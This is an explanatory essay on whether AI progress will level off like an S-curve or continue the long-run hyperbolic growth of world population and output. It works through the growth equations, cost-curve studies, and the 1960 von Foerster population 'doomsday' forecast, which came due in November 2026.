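# Long-run hyperbolic growth and the S-curve argument about AI

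## What is hyperbolic growth, and how does it answer the S-curve argument?

Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises as the growing quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. World population and world economic output seem to have grown roughly this way for thousands of years, until birth rates fell in the twentieth century. People now cite this pattern in debates about artificial intelligence because it bears on the common forecast that AI progress will level off, as progress in earlier technologies did.

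### The S-curve argument

An S-curve is growth that starts out roughly exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling, and levels off. Gautam Mukunda applied the idea to AI in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. He writes that technologies spread slowly at first, then explosively, and then saturate. After jet engines made flying fast and affordable in the late 1950s, air passenger traffic grew 14% a year for two decades. It now grows at a fraction of that rate, and planes fly barely faster than they did in 1958. He expects the same of AI: "The S-curve for AI will eventually flatten, because all S-curves do."

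S-curves flatten by definition, so the claim that needs support is that AI's growth follows one. Most proponents argue from earlier cases. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which ran into physical limits on shedding heat, and Metcalfe's law, which ties a network's value to its number of users and ran into the limit of the human population. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis makes the older and broader argument that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve.

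Mukunda also argues that AI in particular should have a ceiling, because extra intelligence helps little with many problems. He cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision would require allowing for the gravitational pull of the spectators.

Even if a ceiling exists, we can't infer its height or date from the S-curve argument. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to find where the curve bends, using data from METR. METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. It had found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and put its steepest point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote. They intended this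 as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile, and granted that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, describes a projected plateau in AI progress that the next model did not follow. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually bends and disputes only the timing. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the current run of AI progress began in 2019, this rule gives a median of seven more years from 2026, with a 22% chance that the run ends within two.

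### The reply from the long run

A more ambitious reply disputes what the earlier cases show. Mukunda himself expects another technology to take off once AI has flattened, as steam did after sail. If so, the history of any single technology may be a poor guide to the history of all of them together. The reply argues that growth has accelerated over the long run, that a feedback loop explains the acceleration, and that AI could restore the part of the loop that is now missing. The economist Roodman (2020) makes all three points in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, although he did not write it as a response to the S-curve argument.

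The usual measure of long-run economic output is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and reaches about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. GWP thus grew by a factor of about 46,000, or between 15 and 16 doublings, which took nearly 800 years each on average. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

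GWP can rise through growth in population or in income per person. Until about 1800, nearly all of its growth came from population. In a Malthusian economy, extra people absorb the extra output, so income per person stays near subsistence. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) traces this view to Thomas Malthus in 1798. Roodman's GWP figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person per year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence.

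So the first step of the reply depends on how reliable such numbers are, and on whether they show one long acceleration or a few separate jumps with steady growth in between. It also depends on whether it is logically possible for a whole economy to keep speeding up when every technology in it levels off.

The feedback depends on ideas being nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. A field is rival because one farmer's crop keeps out another's, but any number of farmers can rotate their crops, so a single discovery can raise harvests everywhere. Roodman borrows Thomas Jefferson's comparison with a candle, which loses no light when it lights another. In a Malthusian economy, a new idea raises output, the output feeds more people, and more people come up with more ideas, each of which then serves a larger population. This account depends on larger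 populations having innovated faster. It also has to fit the twentieth century, when people grew richer and had fewer children.

That fall in births broke the loop, because extra output no longer led to extra people. AI systems might restore it, because they can do work that people do, including research, and a richer economy can build more of them. Roodman concludes that if the patterns of long-term history continue, another economic explosion will come, and that AI is its most plausible channel. Axios describes a narrower hope within the industry, that AI systems will build better AI systems. The open questions are whether AI workers could restart the loop in the economy as a whole, whether AI research could speed itself up, and what would limit either.

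The same history is also used to support the S-curve argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) notes that world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, a pace that economic models describe as exponential or even hyperbolic. He cites a 2019 United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad considers this a clear case of accelerating growth that turned into an S-curve. He asks those who expect runaway growth in AI to show that high growth rates would last while machine intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.

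Defenders of the long-run reply can accept Thorstad's facts. They would add that population flattened because of people's choices about children, and that no such choice limits the number of computers. That is a fair point, but it removes only one known cause of levelling off. His other candidates remain, such as scarce resources and ideas that get harder to find.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

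The three kinds of growth differ in how the percentage growth rate changes over time. This rate is g = (dy/dt)/y, where y is the quantity that grows and dy/dt is the amount it gains per year.

Exponential growth has the equation

dy/dt = k·y

so g equals k at every size. The solution is y = y₀·e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is always ln 2/k. At 2% a year it is about 35 years, whether the economy is that of a village or of the world.

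Logistic growth, the S-curve, adds a ceiling K:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K)

Now g equals k·(1 − y/K) and falls steadily as y rises. The growth rate is still 99% of k when y is at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% of k at a tenth of the ceiling. The two curves therefore nearly coincide for a long stretch, so early data are of little use for locating the ceiling. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has dropped to half of k and the curve is at its steepest, which is the point Ge and colleagues tried to date. After that, each year's gain is smaller than the last.

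Hyperbolic growth has the equation

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B greater than 0

and its growth rate is g = s·y^B. The constant s sets the overall pace. The exponent B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. With B = 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate. With B = 0, size makes no difference and the equation is exponential again. In the technical paper behind his essay, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts B at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE.

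A quantity that follows this equation reaches infinity at a finite date, the blow-up date, and a short calculation gives the time left. Since g is proportional to y^B, g itself grows at B times the rate at which y grows. In symbols, dg/dt = B·g². Now consider 1/g. Its rate of change is −(dg/dt)/g², which is simply −B. So 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year, and after

1/(B·g) years

it reaches zero, where g and y are both infinite. Roodman arrives at the same place through the full solution, y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B). The bracket shrinks to zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), and because s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, this is again 1/(B·g).

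If B = 1 and the starting growth rate is 0.05% a year, the formula gives 1/0.0005, or 2,000 years. When B = 1, the time left is inversely proportional to y, so it halves whenever y doubles.

| Size (start = 1) | Years elapsed | Growth rate per year | Length of next doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 0.2% | 250 |
| 8 | 1,750 | 0.4% | 125 |
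| 16 | 1,875 | 0.8% | 62.5 |
| 32 | 1,937.5 | 1.6% | 31.25 |

Suppose an economy takes 1,000 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, their total time (1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on) never exceeds 2,000 years. For nearly all of the first thousand years, the economy grows by less than a tenth of a percent a year, and someone living then might well call it stagnant. After ten doublings, it is 1,024 times its starting size, and less than two years remain before the 2,000-year limit.

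With a smaller B, growth accelerates more gradually. Each time y doubles, the time left and the doubling time are both multiplied by 2^(−B). For B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 1,000 years, the next three would take roughly 683, 467 and 319 years, and the whole series would fit within about 3,150 years.

GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula 1/(B·g) gives about 50 years until blow-up with B = 0.55, and about 27 with B = 1. These are rough estimates from one growth rate, and Roodman's own statistical fit has a median blow-up year of 2047, sooner than the B = 0.55 estimate. The result is very sensitive to the current growth rate, g. If g halves, the time left doubles. If g holds steady, the time left stays the same, so the blow-up date gets a year later with every year that passes.

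Growth is called superexponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, but such growth need not have a blow-up date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) gives the example dy/dt = y·log(y). Here each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies the rate. The result is a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but still has a finite value at every date. To test whether a growth process has a blow-up date, add up the time that each small step upward takes, all the way to infinity. There is a blow-up date only if the total is finite. Evidence that growth has been accelerating therefore does not by itself show that it was hyperbolic.

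### What a blow-up date means

No real quantity becomes infinite, and the people who use these equations do not expect one to. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that world population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Roodman thinks they were joking. The equation must stop describing the world by that date. Ord compares it to the singularities of physics, from which physicists infer that some effect missing from their model has to take over before that point.

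One such effect is delay. The equation assumes that innovation is continuous and spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions come in separate steps and take time to catch on, and Roodman points out that such lags are enough to rule out infinity. In the example with B = 1, the last two years would have to contain an endless series of doublings, the first taking about a year and later ones taking days and then seconds. Long before that, growth would be limited by the time it takes to construct buildings and train workers. Roodman also added natural resources that a growing economy uses up. In that simulation, output took off as before and then collapsed.

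An equation can be useful even if it eventually fails. Biologists use exponential growth to model the early days of an epidemic, though it cannot last forever either. Ord argues that a hyperbola may likewise fit well over a huge range of sizes, and explain why growth is speeding up, before some upper bound takes over. The S-curve argument could then be correct that AI has a ceiling, and the long-run reply correct that growth will accelerate first. The disagreement would be about how much room for growth is left below the ceiling. In the example with B = 1, a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting size would have little visible effect for the first nineteen centuries, and most of the growth would come after that.

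## If every technology levels off, can the whole economy still accelerate?

It is mathematically possible for the whole economy to accelerate even if every technology levels off. A simple example is an economy in which only one technology matters at a time, and each one doubles output along an S-curve and then adds nothing more. Every technology saturates, as Mukunda describes, but whether total output does too depends on when the next technology arrives.

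If a new technology arrives every 100 years, and each one doubles output before levelling off, output grows exponentially at about 0.7% a year, with no ceiling.

If each gap is half the last (100 years, then 50, then 25), the gaps never add up to more than 200 years. Each time a technology finishes, output is 200/(200 − t) times its starting level, where t is the number of years since the start. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1 and a blow-up date of year 200.

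If each gap is twice as long as the last, output at those moments is 1 + t/100 times its starting level. It rises by the same amount every century, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

| Technologies completed | Output (start = 1) | Year reached if gaps stay at 100 | Year reached if gaps halve | Year reached if gaps double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 150 | 300 |
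| 3 | 8 | 300 | 175 | 700 |
| 5 | 32 | 500 | 193.75 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 | 102,300 |

Ten technologies that each level off after a single doubling can thus multiply output by 1,024 in 200 years, 1,000 years or 102,300 years, depending on the gaps between them. Growth is hyperbolic if each gap is shorter than the last by any fixed proportion. That proportion can be less than half, as it is with Roodman's B of 0.55.

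Gaps can also shrink too slowly to produce a blow-up date. If the nth gap lasts 100/n years (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the gaps approach zero but their sum has no limit, so growth speeds up forever, as in Ord's double exponential. Adoption time can also prevent a blow-up. If adoption can never take less than ten years, the economy with halving gaps settles after about 190 years into doubling once a decade. Its growth is then exponential again, though ten times as fast as at the start.

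The example also assumes that every technology adds as much, in percentage terms, as the one before. Suppose instead that one arrives every century, but the first raises output by 100%, the next by 50%, the next by 25% and so on. Output then never reaches five times its starting level, even though new technologies keep coming forever. The S-curve argument holds only if our economy is like this. Showing that it is would require evidence that new technologies are arriving more slowly or adding less, and the fact that each one levels off isn't evidence of either.

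### Do real industries level off?

The example may also concede too much to the S-curve argument, because many technologies seem to improve steadily for decades. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to aluminium and beer, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by fitting each one to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

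Under a generalised Moore's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Of the formulas compared, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Computers were unusual only in how fast they improved. Beer and offshore gas pipelines also improved exponentially, but more slowly.

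Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found a similar pattern in 53 technologies. They modelled each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the cost falls by a typical percentage each year and random shocks permanently shift its path. Under this model, the forecast errors of very different technologies followed one common distribution. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

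This is good evidence that costs can fall exponentially for decades in ordinary industries, but weaker evidence that they don't level off later. None of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tested has a ceiling, so their comparison could not have favored an S-curve. The fit to an exponential also ranged from very good to rather poor.

Another problem is that production was still growing roughly exponentially in almost every industry, which is why the two laws gave such similar forecasts. The forecasts would diverge once a market filled up. When yearly production stops growing, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last, so under Wright's law costs fall more slowly each year. An S-curve in a product's adoption could therefore slow its improvement, but few industries in the data are old enough to show this.

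The laws have also worked less well for whole countries. *Technological knowledge progress* applied them to 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. The results were mixed, and different laws implied very different speeds of improvement.

Commenters on researcher Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) debated this question. One argued that most industries start with a fast S-curve, then plateau and often decline. Another replied that productivity in semiconductors, farming, batteries and manufacturing had risen fairly continuously for decades or centuries. The second commenter agreed that adoption follows an S-curve, since a product can't have more users than there are people, but saw no such limit on productivity. A third cited the two cost studies. The first thought many of the lines in Farmer and Lafond's graphs were bending,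 while the third saw only a few that did. Both agreed that judging by eye would not settle it.

The first commenter's argument about suppliers is more convincing than the graphs. An industry's costs can fall because its suppliers improve, even if its own methods stay the same. A smooth line for one industry may therefore be the sum of many S-curves in others. Testing this would require holding input prices constant.

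Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as one technology. Vacuum tubes levelled off, but the cost of a calculation kept falling as people moved from gears to relays, tubes and then transistors. *The real cost of sequencing*, a review of computing in genetics, describes the long exponential trends in computing as the combination of S-curves from separate innovations. On this view both commenters can be right, one about the individual technologies and the other about their combined effect.

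### A succession of S-curves, or one large one

The inventor Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that the gaps between technologies should shrink because people use the best methods of one stage to create the next. He accepts that each approach, or "paradigm", gives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential, but says that another then takes over. In his account, Moore's law was the fifth paradigm in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but computing power to keep growing.

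His evidence is a plot of speed per thousand dollars for 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. That is faster than exponential growth, sustained across several technologies that each leveled off. But the plot covers a single industry, which attracted a rising share of the world's money and talent, so it can't stand in for the whole economy.

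Kurzweil also makes the broader claim that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. This is slower than in the stacked example, where the gap halved with each new technology. If the gap halves every decade, the gap before the nth shift is roughly proportional to 1/n, so shifts accelerate without a blow-up date. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite, and that the "singularity" he predicts is a rupture only from a human point of view.

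Modis agrees that new S-curves replace old ones, but he argues that the small curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three. Both are fair examples of a succession that ended, but both totals had a fixed limit, because there are only so many stable elements to discover and a country has only so much use for track. The dispute is over whether the economy has such a limit within reach.

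He also draws the opposite conclusion from faster turnover. In his scheme, the steps are longest and largest halfway up the big curve and become shorter and smaller near the top. He imagines a worker on a loading dock who notices that the names on the computer boxes change three times as often as they used to. The worker could deduce that the technology inside is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same change as a sign of acceleration. Short gaps between models are compatible with both views, so deciding between them requires knowing how much each new model improves on the last.

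Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* used Modis's list of 28 milestones, which runs from the Big Bang to the Internet, according to *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024). Modis treats all the milestones as equally important and assumes that a milestone brought more change the sooner the next one followed. His earlier analysis put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078 if change followed an S-curve. If change grew exponentially, the analysis put them in 2009 and 2015, with change becoming infinite within a year of 2022.

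Both forecasts were wrong. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than Modis's S-curve predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential did. He has since fitted a new S-curve to 14 milestones in human history, starting with the domestication of fire, and now expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. The curve's peak, previously in the mid-1990s, now falls between the Internet and AI.

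Both versions are weak evidence. All the milestones before the Renaissance fit a plain exponential, so the bend depends on the last half dozen. Modis himself says that recent milestones may only seem crowded together because people remember recent events better than distant ones, though he thinks this doesn't affect the greatest milestones. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the Journal of Big History, fits a hyperbola to the same series, so the dates do little to show which of the three kinds of curve we are on.

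Modis has firmer evidence from the output of the United States, because it is a measured total. He found that an S-curve with its midpoint around 2013 fitted the country's real gross domestic product about three times better than an exponential. This suggests that growth in one leading economy has been slowing. The fit doesn't show why, but slower population growth is one possible cause.

His figures for world population show how much the choice of period matters. When he fits an S-curve to the years since 1950, the curve is steepest in 1997. When he fits one to the years since the time of Christ, it levels off at 1.75 trillion people, nearly 300 times the population of 1999. He concedes that this number has a huge margin of error, but he thinks it entirely possible that further S-curves will follow the present one. If so, the S-curve for the total may have a ceiling so high that it has no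 bearing on the next few centuries.

### Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling

Suppose, then, that the whole economy does have a ceiling, K. The hyperbolic equation can take the same extra factor that turns exponential growth into an S-curve:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)·(1 − y/K)

The growth rate is now g = s·y^B·(1 − y/K). As y rises, the term y^B raises the growth rate and the bracket lowers it. At first the bracket has little effect, as in an ordinary S-curve. The growth rate rises until y reaches B/(1 + B) of the ceiling K, which is 50% for B = 1 and about 35% for B = 0.55, and then falls to zero.

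The economy with halving gaps, for example, starts out growing at 0.5% a year and, without a ceiling, would become infinitely large in year 200. The table shows the smooth version of its path with a ceiling of 1,000 times its starting size.

| Output (start = 1) | Year reached without ceiling | Year reached with ceiling | Growth rate per year with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180.0 | 180.5 | 5% |
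| 100 | 198.0 | 198.9 | 45% |
| 500 | 199.6 | 201.0 | 125% |
| 900 | 199.8 | 201.6 | 45% |
| 990 | 199.8 | 202.1 | 5% |

This economy takes almost 199 years to reach a tenth of its ceiling, less than a year longer than it would take without a ceiling. Nearly nine-tenths of its total growth then happens in about three years. A hyperbola fitted to the data up to year 190 would match it very closely and give a good forecast for most of the next decade, but it would give no evidence of the ceiling.

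An economy that also starts out growing at 0.5% a year, but follows an ordinary S-curve to the same ceiling, needs about 1,380 years to get halfway. Ord makes the general point that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description at an earlier date than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level. The blow-up date is a reason to expect growth to end early, but it doesn't determine the height of the ceiling, which depends on physics, resources and what people want.

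### How much room is left?

Energy gives a rough measure of the room left for growth. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use roughly 20 terawatts from all sources. The ratio is about 8,700, or 13 doublings, which is almost as many as GWP has gone through since 10,000 BCE.

How long that room would last depends on the kind of growth. If energy use grows 2.3% a year, it rises tenfold each century, and the 13 doublings take nearly 400 years. If the first doubling took 30 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all 13 would fit into 60 years.

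Output could level off above or below the sunlight figure. It can grow faster than energy use if people find more valuable things to do with each unit of energy. Almost all of the sun's light also misses the Earth, and capturing it would allow about 31 further doublings. But collecting all the sunlight that does reach the planet would mean covering it, and shortages of land, materials or demand could stop growth much sooner.

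Modis puts the remaining room for growth far lower, at around a factor of ten. He argues that something that grows has no serious impact on society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, so anything that already matters has at most three or four doublings left. He supports this with American oil production, Moore's law and twentieth-century population. But this can't be right as a general rule, because the world economy of Roman times mattered a great deal to the people in it, and output has since grown by far more than a factor of ten.

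His point about demand is stronger. Buyers no longer ask for thinner pocket calculators or faster cars, and he expects them to lose interest in extra computing power long before it reaches any physical limit. But that would limit growth in only one product. When people stopped paying for thinner calculators, they spent the money on something else, so demand would limit the whole economy only if people ran out of things to want.

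A very distant limit can still matter. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy grew 2% a year, a rate most people would regard as unremarkable, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. He also cites a calculation that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500.

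Faster growth reaches the same limit sooner. By his estimate, an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

The obvious objection is that value doesn't have to consist of matter. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answers by making the assumptions as generous as he can. Let the best second of someone's life be worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Let a person live a whole year of such seconds, and let every atom in the galaxy be such a person. Growth of 2% a year would reach even that total in about 9,000 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this moves the date by little more than a century.)

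He grants that this is no proof, since someone might one day value an experience at an arbitrarily large sum. But he doubts that a growth rate only a couple of centuries old should be the default expectation for the next ten thousand years.

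## How was the pattern found, and what became of the date in November 2026?

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the title gave the date on which the curve reached infinity. That date has now passed, so anyone can check the forecast.

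### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster and his two co-authors started from the S-curve. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser, because its members compete for food and space. The resulting logistic curve fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. A population with close enough links is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may cope better with hazards and live better, so the growth rate could rise as the population grows.

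They therefore made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant to find from the data. This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect B of 1/k. They gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, excluding any that they suspected of merely repeating others. A least-squares fit gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. An exponent of 0.99 means that B is about 1.01, so this is almost exactly the B = 1 case. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7%.

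The fit put the blow-up date at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, or from 2021 to 2032. The decimals correspond to the middle of November, but the margin is far too wide to single out a month. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke.

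In the same playful spirit, the paper calculates that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures compare one extrapolation with another, so they don't test the formula. The paper also runs the formula backwards. This gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is at least conceivable, but it puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper says that the idea of a communicating population loses its meaning that far back.

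### Three decades on schedule

Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* recounts that the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and his co-authors replied that fertility and mortality alone might be enough to describe fruit flies but not people, and that Coale should ask a physicist to help him with the equations.

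The insults reflected a disagreement about method. Demographers build forecasts from births and deaths, while the engineers looked only at total population, on the theory that cooperation would keep raising it. For a while the total grew as the engineers expected. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later checks in the same journal: James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987).

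The table compares the formula with the population milestones from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The last row uses the figure of about 8.3 billion from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Recorded compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
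| 1 | 0.095 | 0.3 | about 3 times as high |
| 1600 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 35% higher |
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 | 18% higher |
| 1927 | 1.88 | 2 | 7% higher |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3 | 7% higher |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4 | 14% higher |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5 | 7% higher |
| 1999 | 6.64 | 6 | 10% lower |
| 2026 (formula for 1 January) | 205 | 8.3 | 96% lower |

The match is poor in the first row, so the claim that the formula describes two millennia depends heavily on which ancient estimates one believes. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) uses a lower figure for antiquity, about 200 million, but in its data the population then stayed nearly constant for more than 500 years, which no hyperbola can fit. Between 1804 and 1999, however, the formula was never off by more than about a fifth, and its figures for the last four decades of that period were forecasts.

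World population fell below the predicted curve in the 1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, finds that it was still above the curve in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the prediction first became inaccurate around 1993.

But about twenty years before that, population growth had already fallen below the rate the equation required. Between 1960 and 1974, population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, compared with the required 1.7%. Over the next 13 years it grew by 1.7% a year, compared with 2.1%, and in 1987–1999 by 1.5%, compared with 3%. When Umpleby reported in 1987 that population was ahead of schedule, the total was still ahead but the growth rate was not. The lead built up by the early 1970s took two decades to run out. The growth rate is therefore a better test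 than the total of whether a hyperbolic trend is continuing.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues use 206 population figures to plot 1 divided by the growth rate, which for a hyperbola falls in a straight line to zero at the blow-up date. They find such a line over about 290 years of the industrial era, and it would reach zero in 2026. For the past six decades, however, the trend has run the other way. An advantage of their method is that it doesn't require choosing a blow-up date beforehand. But they smoothed the scattered historical estimates before using them, which can make a trend look more regular than it was.

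They also suggest that AI growth could follow the same course as population growth, with the constraints that any system meets keeping it from reaching a singularity. The population figures can't support this, because they show only that one hyperbolic trend ended, which doesn't mean that others must end for the same reason.

### Other dates, and a steeper curve for output

Johansen and Sornette repeated the original analysis four decades later, using United Nations population figures up to 1998. They first picked a blow-up year, such as 2030, 2040 or 2050, and then looked for the exponent that best fit the data for that year. A later blow-up year improved the fit to recent data but worsened the fit to early data.

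The exponent and the date depend on each other, because the time left is 1/(B·g). At a growth rate of 2% a year, an exponent of 1 (B = 1) puts the blow-up 50 years away, and an exponent of 2 (B = 0.5) puts it 100 years away. Both curves grow at the same rate today, so they are hard to tell apart using recent data.

When Johansen and Sornette fitted both the exponent and the blow-up date to the data, they got 1.9 and 2078. They then added a wave to the curve, with swings that come faster as the blow-up date gets nearer, and got 1.4 and 2056. These fits correspond to a scale effect, B, of about 0.5 and 0.7. Von Foerster and colleagues had found a B of 1, up to twice as large, from much the same history.

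They repeated the fit that included the wave after dropping points from the beginning or end of the series, and got 2052, plus or minus ten years. That margin excludes the result for data ending in 1970, which differed markedly from the others, and it is valid only if the curve has the right shape. With their published constants, the version that goes to infinity in 2078 gives roughly 12 billion people for 2026, nearly 50% more than the actual population. For the time of Christ, it gives only about 11 million.

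Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970. They took the slowdown as a sign that the predicted change of regime had begun, and compared it to a coin spinning ever faster on a table until friction stops it. This is a reasonable way to think about singularities, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because continued acceleration would also have counted in its favor.

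They found that estimated world output since the year 0 had also grown faster than exponentially. Blow-up years of 2040, 2050 and 2060 all fitted the output data quite well, so these data gave no more precise a date.

Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, found a more specific pattern in output. Angus Maddison's estimates of world gross domestic product (GDP) between the years 1 and 1973 closely follow

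G = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − t)²

where G is in billions of 1990 dollars. Had von Foerster and colleagues possessed these figures, Korotayev remarks, they could have announced an economic doomsday for Saturday, 23 July 2005.

The square means that output grew twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a simple hyperbola with the same blow-up date. Korotayev explains this through the surplus that each person produces above bare subsistence, which in his model rises in proportion to population. Total surplus is the surplus per person times the number of people, so it rises with the square of population.

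An exponent of 2 corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman later estimated for GWP. The steeper curve has the smaller B because output doubles twice while population doubles once, so the same rise in the growth rate is spread over more doublings.

Korotayev's curve explains 99.9% of the variation in Maddison's output figures, but a curve can do that by matching just the last few points, because output was so much larger in the twentieth century than before. It can still miss the early points badly in percentage terms. The output forecast failed much faster than the population forecast. For 2000, the formula gives $561 trillion, about 15 times the output in Roodman's series.

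Korotayev also considers why historians would object to the idea of a worldwide coalition. In the year 1000, people in Tasmania, Hawaii and the Kalahari were not cooperating with anyone in China. He answers that most of the world's people lived in a connected belt across Eurasia and North Africa, through which crops, livestock, the wheel and ironworking spread over centuries or millennia. Tasmania had about 4,000 inhabitants, too few to affect the world total.

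The spread of crops and metals is good evidence that this belt existed. Korotayev also treats the hyperbolic trend as evidence that people were connected, which is circular if the connection is also meant to explain the trend. He attributes the trend to the feedback between population and ideas, as the economist Michael Kremer did in 1993.

### What happened on the day

Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population would have been doubling about every five years by 2016 and about every six months by the end of 2025. For the day before the blow-up date, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land. The authors had written of their great-great-grandchildren that "they will be squeezed to death". On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people, and many governments were more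 worried about low birth rates than crowding.

*Science* marked the anniversary with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, writes that Birchenall credits the paper with a modelling innovation and describes its early success and eventual failure, but misses the joke. Von Foerster studied self-regulating systems, and on Rocha's reading he wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to their future, and that people should limit their numbers before the planet's limits forced them to.

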